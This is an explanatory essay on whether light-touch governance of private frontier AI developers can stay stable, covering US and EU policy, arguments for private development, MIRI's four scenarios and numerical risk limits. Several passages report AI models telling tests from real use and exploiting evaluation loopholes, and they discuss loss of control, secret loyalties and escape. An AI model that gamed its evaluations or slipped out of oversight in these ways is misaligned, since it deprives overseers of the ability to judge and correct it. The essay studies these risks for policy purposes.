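# Light-touch AI governance with private development: conditions for stability and ways it can fail

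## What light-touch governance is and what it would mean for it to be stable

Light-touch AI governance is an arrangement in which private companies run the development of the most advanced AI systems and governments intervene little. Company leaders choose what to train, how to test it and when to release it. Governments buy AI systems, give advice, ask or require companies to disclose certain information, such as details of new models, and run the courts where people harmed by AI can sue. They don't license developers or require official approval for models.

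The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the companies that build them are frontier developers. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions about biology. Because "frontier" is relative, a model that was at the frontier two years ago no longer is, but it can still do everything it could do then, including anything dangerous.

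### Who does what in the United States

In December 2026 the leaders of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI decide which frontier models Americans get and when. Many such companies have a frontier safety framework, a written policy on testing models for dangerous capabilities and applying safeguards based on the results. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies worldwide that published or updated one in 2025, and found that most risk management was still voluntary. The federal government relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. In September 2026 the five companies just named and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took as a sign that the country would stick to self-regulation.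 Under the June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), developers may give the government up to 30 days with models that have advanced hacking abilities before other trusted partners get them. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. The White House settled the details of the scheme in August but had not published them by September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News). States have their own AI laws, and courts decide who pays for harm after it occurs.

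### Where the boundaries lie

Light-touch governance supplements general law with measures specific to AI: public promises, disclosure duties and access for testers. General law would still apply without any AI statutes, since fraud and computer intrusion are crimes whether or not the culprit uses a model.

Light-touch governance is harder to distinguish from licensing. A drug maker cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it, and a licensing regime would likewise require frontier developers to get approval before releasing a model, or perhaps before starting to train it. The companies would still own their laboratories, choose their research and keep their profits, and would lose only the final decision on whether to proceed.

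Real proposals can fall on both sides of this line. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft from Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, give the federal government power to block models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. It fits easily within a light touch, since a company makes its own choice and answers for it later. Whether the blocking power fits depends largely on how it would work in practice. If every frontier model had to clear a review, the power would amount to a license. If officials had to single out a particular model and make a case against it, company leaders would still make nearly all the decisions.

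Companies lose much more under arrangements further from light-touch governance. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, sorted the possibilities into four scenarios. The team isn't neutral, since it argues for one of the four, the halt, but its categories are useful even to people who reject that conclusion.

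In the scenario called Light-Touch, the US government stays out of the daily operations and governance of AI companies. It may help with security or require it, since foreign states would otherwise probably steal the models, and it may become a large customer. The team compares this to defense contractors, which run themselves but do a lot of business with the government and follow its security rules. In the US National Project, the government races to develop advanced AI and gain control over AI development everywhere, possibly through one central effort like the Manhattan Project. As in the definition above, the team distinguishes the two scenarios by whether chief executives or boards are in charge, as in Light-Touch, or government officials are, as in the National Project.

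In Off Switch and Halt, countries first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere, including ways to track the specialized chips it needs. They may then use those means to impose a global moratorium until researchers understand the systems well enough to continue. In the last, Threat of Sabotage, countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to wreck them.

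| Arrangement | Who decides whether to build and release a frontier model | What governments do | Nearest of the four scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI-specific rules | Company leaders | Apply general law | Light-Touch |
| Light touch | Company leaders | Buy, advise, seek promises, require disclosure, hear lawsuits | Light-Touch |
| Licensing | Company leaders, if an official agrees | Approve or refuse in advance | None |
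| Government-run project | Officials | Direct the work and guard it from other countries | US National Project |
| Internationally enforced halt | Nobody builds while it lasts; states decide when it ends | Monitor chips and developers across borders | Off Switch and Halt |

Threat of Sabotage has no row because it concerns what states do to one another, not how they treat their own companies. A country could leave its companies alone while a rival threatened their data centers from abroad. The team allows for this overlap, since its open questions about the Light-Touch world include whether China would try sabotage.

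Licensing has a row but no scenario, which is a little awkward because it is probably the most readily available alternative. The team's Light-Touch category extends some way toward it. The category lists measures for reducing competition between companies while keeping government involvement light, including mandatory safety standards, inspections, a cap on the number of firms and central allocation of computing power. The first two are compatible with company leaders deciding what to build, but it is hard to see how the last two are. An official who allocates computing power has a large say in who trains what.

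### The European Union as a partial exception

The European Union has gone further than the United States, and its rules reach American companies that offer their models there. A provider must notify the European Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the serious risks. These include loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The duties already applied in 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can, among other things, demand information or access to a model, fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and make a provider withdraw or recall the model.

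That is much more than a light touch as Washington practices it, where early access to models remains voluntary. Anthropic agreed in June to share its Mythos model with the EU after months of requests, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Since August, a company that blocks an evaluation risks a fine for that alone. Yet Europe is only a partial exception to light-touch governance, because companies there still decide whether to train a model and whether to offer it. The regulator can penalize a company for that decision afterwards, and can reverse it. The Commission's own account contains no general approval step, and it describes technical talks with companies as the first choice, with formal powers in reserve. The Next Web therefore goes too far in concluding that developers now face a world that wants to approve their models first.

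### The risks that matter here

Light-touch governance might handle some complaints about AI well and others badly. The dispute over its stability is mostly about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths or lasting damage to society. Laws and company policies each set their own threshold for what counts as catastrophic.

Misuse is one route to such harm. The MIRI team's definition covers careless people as well as malicious ones, and its leading example is biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues use the narrower term "malicious use" but include much smaller crimes, such as scams and blackmail.

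Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Sources define the term differently, which can confuse arguments about it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses it to mean that AI disempowers humanity as a whole, with extinction the likely result. Bengio and colleagues classify it as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. A person could think it quite likely that some AI system will temporarily escape its developer's control, and very unlikely that humanity will never regain control of it. The definition at the start of this paragraph rightly leaves open whether the loss is permanent.

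The two dangers call for restraint at different points. Misuse needs a user, so a developer can reduce it by controlling who gets a model and what the model will help with. Loss of control needs no outside user at all. It could begin inside the company, with a model that the public has never seen, and rules that apply only at release would then come too late. (The MIRI team also counts war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule among the catastrophes to avoid. Both depend on much besides the way one country treats its AI companies.)

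### Three meanings of "stable"

Whether light-touch governance is stable depends on what "stable" means, and people who argue about it often mean different things. Some mean that companies keep their safety commitments when competitors press them (kept promises). Others mean that the risk stays within tolerable bounds as models grow more capable (tolerable risk). Still others mean that governments leave the arrangement in place through accidents, elections and international rivalry (political survival). Any one of these can fail while the other two hold.

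A developer can break a promise under competitive pressure even when the risk is tolerable and the government sees no reason to act. For example, a developer that has promised eight weeks of outside testing before each release might give its testers only one week after a rival announces a launch. If the new model is a minor update, far too weak to help anyone build a weapon or to escape human control, the promise has failed but the risk has stayed tolerable throughout. A company that skips the tests on a dangerous model has failed on risk as well, even if no harm follows.

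The requirement that risk stay tolerable can fail even when everyone does what they promised. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A developer could run every test its framework calls for, publish honest results, and still release a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Officials would find the paperwork in order and leave the company alone. The fault would lie in what the company promised to do, so carrying out the promise in good faith would not help.

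Political survival can fail for reasons that have little to do with either. A government might take over a well-run laboratory only because it wants the models for its armed forces and wants nobody else to have them. Voters with other grievances, such as the price of electricity, might also press for new rules even if companies kept all their safety promises. After the November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress, Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to the two rivals for Senate majority leader to ask for a plan on AI from the first day. The letter warns of catastrophe, but also raises household energy bills, water for farms and the disappearance of entry-level jobs.

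Governments can impose many duties on AI companies before they replace light-touch governance, which happens when officials take over the decision to train or release a system. It is easy to overstate how close the United States is to that point. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats are debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen answered his rival Hickenlooper with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and for developer liability. These are positions in a leadership contest, and President Trump could veto any resulting legislation. Even under Van Hollen's plan, a company that had to admit evaluators and pay for harm could still decide for itself what to release. Hickenlooper has suggested that the Senate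 consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human direction. Such a ban would go further than Van Hollen's plan because it would take one choice about what to build away from the companies.

In practice the three affect one another. Broken promises can raise the risk, a bad accident can lead governments to intervene, and fear of new laws can push companies to keep their promises. But an arrangement can survive politically without being safe, and may last for years because its dangers stay out of sight. Its survival isn't always desirable either, since anyone who already finds the risk intolerable will want governments to step in and will see it as a failure if they don't. Someone who sees private development as a temporary stage needs it to last only a few years, far less than someone who sees it as permanent.

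In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the MIRI team doubts that light-touch governance can be stable in the long run, but it doesn't separate two of these meanings of "stable". It makes two predictions, either of which could be right without the other. The first is a political forecast that governments will become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. The second is a claim about risk, that companies will release very capable models openly and malicious people will be able to use them.

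## Why some favour private development, and how they expect it to end

The MIRI team discusses light-touch governance largely because it is already in place and many people assume it will continue. Others argue for it, but most of their arguments concern the near future: how much officials know now, which companies would gain from new rules, and how China would react if the US government took over the AI labs. Fewer people have tried to work out how a long period of private development would end.

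### Rules written too early

Dean Ball, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, was the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan and is skeptical of most proposals for governing AI. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his big worry is that society will lock itself into "some suboptimal dynamic", because early regulation can narrow later choices. Wiblin, who interviewed him, writes in a summary of the conversation that lawmakers might, for example, guard against rogue AI when the real trouble is concentrated power, or regulate models according to the computing power behind them when they should regulate companies. In an earlier essay, which the Alexander Hamilton Institute quotes, Ball similarly argued that it is "backwards" to punish developers for bad outcomes before anyone has reasonable technical standards for a properly functioning model.

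Ball defines superintelligence as AI that is robustly better than humans in all cognitive domains, and he puts the chance of it arriving within 20 years at over 80%. But he thinks a model is unlikely to turn on humanity of its own accord.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst best known for defending "permissionless innovation", reaches a similar position from a different premise. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one in advance should have to show that it would do serious harm. He would leave other harms to courts and existing laws as they occur. Unlike Ball's argument, which weakens as officials learn more about AI, Thierer's would apply even if they knew a great deal.

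Critics now make the complaint about ignorance against proposals to pause recursive self-improvement. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a pause would cover a developer that uses a coding agent to improve its training process, or one that lets an agent run experiments and pick the best results. Lorica isn't sure what a ban would prohibit without an enforceable definition.

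The best reply is that waiting also creates path dependency. In *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous*, Thayer gives the example of social media, where the public ended up with whatever structure emerged by default. *Radical Optionality* starts from much the same uncertainty as Ball but recommends a different policy. It argues that since nobody knows which rules AI will need, governments should start building the capacity to govern it.

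Ball accepts part of this. He agreed on the podcast that making the terrorist liable for a pandemic is little comfort, and he thinks AI companies have some responsibility for reducing harms that people have already discussed at length. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* describes a familiar tension between the strong case against broad rules in advance and risks in hacking and biology that are hard to dismiss. It recommends aiming rules at the point where a risk arises.

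Ignorance seems to me a good reason against detailed rules on how to build a model.

 It is a poor reason against reporting duties, since officials learn about AI from what companies report.

### Rules that protect the largest companies

New rules can also hurt small companies more than large ones, because a large company spreads the cost of lawyers and testers over far more revenue. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor object to policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licenses to build or distribute it and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They call these policies nonproliferation and argue that they would leave fewer companies in the market. Many products would then depend on the same model, and one flaw would expose them all, much as worms once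 spread among computers running Microsoft Windows. Only a few companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs.

Lawmakers can write rules that spare small companies, though. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) defends rules that apply only above a threshold of training compute, the total calculation used to train a model. The usual threshold at the time was 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it was meant to rise as models grew. Only a few companies can afford training runs that large, perhaps once or twice a year, and compliance would cost them a small fraction of the cost of the run. Start-ups and university groups would fall well below the threshold.

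This deals fairly well with compliance costs, although it relies on the kind of threshold that Ball considers the wrong tool, and Belfield admits that better algorithms could undermine it. It does less to protect competition among the leading developers. Under Belfield's plan, developers could eventually have to accept oversight to get large numbers of advanced chips, and regulators could refuse a training run. Officials with that power could keep a challenger out, either deliberately or by being slow.

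### Defenses in place of restrictions

If governments don't restrict models, something else has to limit the damage when people misuse them. Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They argue that a model usually lacks the context to tell good uses from bad ones. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. The main protection therefore has to come later in the attack, from mail filters, secure operating systems, and screening of orders for biological materials.

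Most of the policies they list, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protection, would help whatever AI turns out to be. They also favor open model releases, though more cautiously, and admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues against letting governments block AI releases. It objects that a block restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened and puts the burden on the toolmaker instead of the criminal. It compares such blocks to the US government's attempts to control encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government eventually backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The paper also doubts that restrictions would gain much time,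 because it estimates that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most.

That short gap complicates their own position. If attackers can get frontier capabilities within months, schools, hospitals and power grids have only months to prepare, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the government's record on resilience underwhelming. Their light touch on developers therefore depends on a government that is unusually active everywhere else. Legislators would have to find the money, and agencies that rarely work together would have to coordinate.

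### One project or several

Some plans for AI would merge the leading Western developers into one project. Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), conclude that this is "probably net bad", while stressing how uncertain they are. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is usually taken to mean AI that can do most of the mental work people do.)

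Their main concern is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no rivals with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would have little reason to sell its best systems to outsiders, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because one president can work much more closely with one project than with five. All of this would make a coup easier. Someone inside could train the systems to be secretly loyal to a small group, and fewer independent experts would be in a position to notice. The project's designers could add checks and balances, but the government could drop these more easily than a private company could ignore its competitors.

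*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* offers the best reply. The MIRI team accepts that having many developers may make power grabs less likely, but says someone seeking power could still use extortion and other methods that work against stronger opponents. It also expects AI to produce massive economic inequality even with several developers, and thinks the net effect on the distribution of power is unclear. Each additional project also creates another chance for somebody to build a system that nobody can control.

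The importance of that last problem depends on how likely loss of control is. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, below 10%, and say a higher figure could reverse their conclusion. They also think regulation could feasibly curb the bad effects of racing between Western projects. One of their examples of good governance is a form of licensing, in which a central body must approve the training of significantly more capable AI. Their argument is a decent one for having several developers, but it gives much less support to leaving them unregulated.

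### Alarm in rival states

Private development may also look less threatening to other countries. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a light touch resembles business as usual, and China has less reason to race or to sabotage American laboratories if the United States gives no overt sign that it wants to disempower China. Davidson and Hadshar write that a merger might provoke China to centralize its own development, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan.

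Even when private companies develop AI, their government can publicly describe the work as a race. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". Chinese officials who heard that speech would have little reason to regard American AI as ordinary commerce, though a state-run military project might still alarm them more.

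The MIRI team gives both of these arguments some credit in its ratings of the four scenarios:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship. The team rates Light-Touch better than the National Project on war and lock-in, worse on misuse, and the same on loss of control. These ratings are judgments with no probabilities attached. MIRI's *Summary*, which describes the situation as of April 2026, makes the weaker claim that the risks of war and lock-in may be "slightly lower" than under a national project, and still considers the path much too dangerous.

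### Three possible endings

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* sketches three ways private development might lead to a safer state. In each case, it assumes that alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) turns out to be fairly easy.

In one ending, the United States, with private companies largely in charge of the technology, gains a military lead so decisive that it can force other countries to accept limits on AI. The assumption about alignment is especially demanding here, because the United States has to rely on very powerful systems that it raced to build. Its defenses also have to prevent or withstand retaliation, including from nuclear-armed states. This ending requires little trust from rivals beforehand, but afterwards everyone else has to trust the United States not to abuse its position.

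A company might become a de facto world government without planning any conquest. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that this happens to the first project to build AGI, if AI improves itself fast enough. Davidson and Hadshar suggest ways to keep one project from dominating, such as making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. Anyone who favors private development because it spreads power should want to avoid this outcome.

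In another possible ending, many actors have powerful AI and rely on defensive acceleration, the strategy of developing protective technologies faster than AI makes attacks easier. This ending requires the least trust but the strongest defenses. Threats of retaliation don't deter a suicidal terrorist, so defenders must be able to block each kind of weapon. The MIRI team thinks this is unlikely for biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make all of these harder to get. The MIRI team agrees that controls on dangerous supplies would improve the odds, but expects them to require much more government involvement.

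The remaining ending is a verified agreement between states, along the lines of a 2024 proposal by O'Keefe called Chips for Peace. The United States and China let each other monitor their AI projects, so each can see that the other isn't building superintelligence or seeking a decisive advantage. They then raise the capabilities of their systems slowly. Inspection greatly reduces the need for trust, although both sides still have to believe that it would catch a secret project. If one side is caught cheating, the agreement could collapse and lead to threats of sabotage. There is still a need for defenses against groups that never signed.

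Belfield describes a similar system, in which an international agency would check each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries that failed the check could not import advanced chips. A registry would give every chip an identity, and auditors would randomly check where the chips were. Some steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies in the world, which makes the system more practical than it may sound. It would stop working if developers learned to train frontier models with far fewer chips, or with chips spread across many places.

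Alignment is harder for an agreement to address. The MIRI team points out that states can't currently ban misaligned AI while allowing other progress, because there is no reliable way to tell the two apart. Inspectors could count chips perfectly and still approve a model that later escapes control. If regulators had to approve each training run, as Belfield suggests they eventually might, the agreement would also end light-touch governance.

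### Whether private development needs a plan

The MIRI team says it knows of nobody who has satisfactorily laid out a plan for continuing on the present course without a major risk of extinction. People who favor private development might answer that they don't need one yet. Narayanan and Kapoor, who give the clearest version of this answer, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners saw little benefit from electric power until they had redesigned their factories around it, which took nearly 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that someone planning for the early Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about industrial society but could not have predicted computers. Because they reject the idea of a sudden takeoff in AI, they see no need to look further ahead.

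Some evidence from 2026 fits this picture. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, in the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), describes the adoption of generative AI as thoroughly normal, even boring. However, the evaluator METR reported in November that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. That doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who say their argument holds however fast the underlying methods improve. But *AI Is Not Normal Technology* fairly objects that gradual early effects don't show that later ones will be gradual.

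The answer works much better for jobs and economic growth than for catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their 2026 essay that an attacker doesn't have to wait for hospitals and law firms to reorganize. Their original analysis also excludes military AI, so it can't settle whether private development leads to war.

Recent events have weakened their view that the risks come mainly from using AI rather than developing it. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes how AI companies' experiments last summer led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not yet released the models involved, so the harm occurred without any customer adopting them. A developer can also put a new model to work on its successor straight away, without waiting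 for the rest of the economy to adopt it.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the law to set a "speed limit" on AI building the next AI, and that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version internally. A speed limit could give alignment researchers and governments more time to work toward whichever of the three endings they hope for, but it would not by itself bring any of them about.

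Ball imagines a much smaller government in which AI handles the technical work and people make the political decisions, and he expects society to "muddle through well enough" on alignment. He describes this outcome but not how to reach it. MIRI's claim is hard to prove, since a good plan could exist that the team finds unconvincing, but none of these proposals refutes it. Slow adoption would give society time to adjust to AI at work, but a dangerous model could still do harm before most people had begun to use it.

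## How much risk is tolerable, and how it adds up

Whether private development keeps risk tolerable depends on what limit people set and whose risk they count. A chemical plant mainly endangers its neighbors, but a catastrophe caused by any frontier developer could reach everyone. Five developers could therefore each stay within a limit while together exposing the public to about five times that risk. Older industries have worked on such limits for decades, and in those industries the company creating the danger doesn't make the final decision about how much risk is acceptable.

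### Limits in other industries

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Unacceptable risks rule out an activity whatever its benefits, except in unusual circumstances. Broadly acceptable risks, below about a one in a million chance of death a year, are so small that HSE usually requires no further action to reduce them. Tolerable risks lie in between. People put up with them for benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided the company keeps them as low as reasonably practicable. A company whose risks are below the unacceptable level must still take any further precaution that is worth its cost.

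| Danger | Upper limit | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker, UK | 1 in 1,000 a year | HSE |
| Death of a member of the public from a risk imposed on them, UK | 1 in 10,000 a year | HSE |
| Accident killing 50 or more people at one major industrial site, UK | 1 in 5,000 a year | HSE |
| Radiation accident killing 100 or more people at one nuclear site, UK | 1 in 100,000 a year | Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) |
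| Prompt death of a nuclear plant's neighbor in a reactor accident, US | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
| Failure that prevents an aircraft from flying and landing safely, US | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Federal Aviation Administration |

HSE took the limit for 50 deaths from a dispute over industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that it would be just tolerable after improvements. The limit is therefore based on a political judgment about how much risk people near the site should have to accept.

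Regulators don't apply these limits mechanically. HSE calls its figures guidelines and warns that numerical estimates can mislead when used alone. The NRC set its goals in a policy statement, which it notes was not a regulation, though the statement influenced later rules. According to a 2026 draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, the British nuclear limits have no legal status either. But inspectors can check an operator's calculations, and an operator that exceeds the limits has to show that it can't reasonably do better in the short term, or inspectors may consider shutting the facility down.

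### Thresholds in AI

Frontier AI developers set their own risk limits and mostly describe them in words rather than numbers. A typical frontier safety framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI defines its "High" threshold as capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes this definition, scored OpenAI 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity.

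The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) also gave Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta 0% on that criterion in its July 2025 scores, and gave xAI 50%. All five companies got 0% for their process for deciding how much risk to tolerate, so none had an equivalent of the Canvey Island debate.

Companies have a decent reason to use capability thresholds, because they can test what a model does but can't observe the probability of a catastrophe. But as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), capability shows mainly that harm is possible. The risk also depends on things outside the model, such as who is trying to misuse it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) found that thresholds were still largely qualitative and that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" were too vague to enforce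 consistently. Two companies could apply that phrase honestly and still accept risks that differ tenfold.

### Adding up small risks

Suppose that each of *n* developers has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in any one year. A developer gets through a year without one with probability 1 − *p*. If the developers and the years are all independent, the chance that everyone gets through *T* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *nT* times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

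1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*nT*</sup>

With 5 developers and a 0.5% chance each per year, this comes to about 22% over 10 years. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured *p*. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one catastrophe in 10 years |
|---|---|
| 5 developers, 0.5% a year each, all independent | 22% |
| 10 developers | 39% |
| *p* is 0.1% | 5% |
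| *p* starts at 0.5% and falls by a fifth each year | 11% |
| *p* starts at 0.5% and rises by a fifth each year | 48% |
| Half of each developer's risk comes from a cause that strikes all five at once | 14% |
| All of it does | 5% |

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Developers use similar methods, so a flaw in one company's approach to alignment is probably present in the others'. Shared causes make failures cluster, so a decade with no catastrophe is more likely for the same *p*. They may also make the bad decades worse, since several systems would fail at once. But adding developers may raise everyone's *p* by increasing competition, which the formula leaves out.

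Over a longer period, the trend in *p* matters more than its starting value. If *p* stays at 0.5%, the combined chance of catastrophe from five independent developers passes 50% after about 28 years and keeps rising toward 100%. If *p* starts at 0.5% but halves every year, the combined chance never exceeds 5%. Anyone who hopes that private development can last indefinitely therefore needs a reason to expect *p* to keep falling quickly, even as models become more capable.

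The illustrative 0.5% is also very high by the standards of other industries. ONR's limit for an accident that kills 100 people is 1 in 100,000 a year. If five AI developers had to share that limit equally, each would be allowed a risk of only 1 in 500,000, which is 2,500 times lower than 0.5%.

Several AI developers could each meet HSE's limit for individuals, a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, and together exceed it. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 1% of the world's population, more than 80 million people. A developer with a 0.5% chance of causing it each year exposes an average person to a 1 in 20,000 annual risk of death, which is half the limit. Five such developers together impose a risk of about 1 in 4,000, or two and a half times the limit. The example also shows why regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. A limit on individual risk alone would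 allow a company to run a 0.5% chance each year of killing more than 80 million people.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk one company's model adds to the risk already created by everyone else's. Considering it makes sense when, for example, a model only repeats what a textbook explains, because withholding that model protects nobody. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally recommends measuring the absolute increase in risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. Percentages can mislead because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

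Measuring marginal risk becomes a problem when the baseline includes other companies' dangerous models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six companies referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A company using this measure might relax its safeguards because a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI's conditions for doing so include staying more protective than the rival and announcing the change.

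If companies limit only the risk that each new AI model adds, the total risk can keep rising toward certainty. Suppose that society would tolerate a 2% annual chance of catastrophe from all AI models together, and that each company releases a model only if it adds no more than half a percentage point to the existing total. If five companies each release a model that just passes, and the risks are independent, the total is about 2.5%, which is already too high. The old models stay in use and each company releases another, which it compares with the new, higher baseline. After four rounds the total is 9.5%, and after forty it is 63%, even though every release passed the test.

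*marginal risk is bs*, an essay in the newsletter The Real AI, points out that a company can also pass by dividing its progress into smaller steps. A model that would add a full percentage point fails, but two successive models that add half a point each pass.

One reader of the essay replied with a case in which the marginal risk is small because the total is so large. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence, and whichever builds one first has a 90% chance of failing to align it well enough to prevent disaster. The total risk is about 89%. With only two developers it would be about 86%, so each of the three can say that it adds less than three percentage points, even though the entire 89% would disappear if all three stopped.

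Other industries use relative standards too, but they choose the baseline differently. Williams and colleagues mention a European transport principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. That baseline maintains or raises standards, whereas comparison with the least careful rival lowers them. An aviation regulator, for example, would be unlikely to let an airline cut maintenance because a competitor has had more crashes.

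### When one developer stops alone

Companies make the serious counterargument that one developer stopping alone may not make anyone safer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on the argument that if a careful developer pauses, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

The formula helps show when this argument is right. In the original example, if one of the five developers leaves and nothing else changes, the ten-year risk falls from 22% to 18%. But customers and researchers may move to the remaining four, who may also take less care without a safety-minded rival. If each of their annual risks rises from 0.5% to about 0.63%, the total risk returns to 22%, and any further rise makes it higher than before. The argument is stronger for a developer that is much safer than the others. If the one that leaves had an annual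 risk of only 0.1%, a rise among the others from 0.5% to 0.53% would cancel the benefit.

Most companies probably think they are more careful than their rivals. To check, they would need to know how capable a rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, and Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have this information. Even if a company correctly judges that its model is safer than a rival's, the model may still add risk. A terrorist might not know which model has the weakest safeguards, or might get more help from two models together than from either alone. The risk of accidents also grows with the number of people who use weakly protected models.

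*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept the collective problem but note that an escape clause based on marginal risk gives a company a reason to call its own contribution small even when it isn't. At most, the argument from marginal risk justifies one company in continuing, and it gives the public no reason to think that the total risk is tolerable.

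### Putting numbers on *p*

Several groups want AI companies to move toward numerical limits on risk. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting systems by expected harm and specifying in advance what a company must do at each level. Expected harm is usually probability multiplied by severity, so a 1 in 10 chance of 10,000 deaths counts the same as a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million. A regulator especially worried about very large accidents would need an additional limit for those.

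To place a system in a tier, someone has to estimate the probability. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from industries such as nuclear power. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into tracing how a hazard could lead to harm and then estimating how likely and severe that harm would be.

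An analyst might guess that 10 groups a year seriously try to use a model for a biological attack, that 5% get past its safeguards, that 2% of those then produce a working weapon, and that 10% of the weapons cause a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives 0.1% a year. All four numbers are invented, and small errors in them compound. If each could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be anywhere from about 0.001%, which would satisfy a nuclear regulator, to about 8%, which is far more than one would accept.

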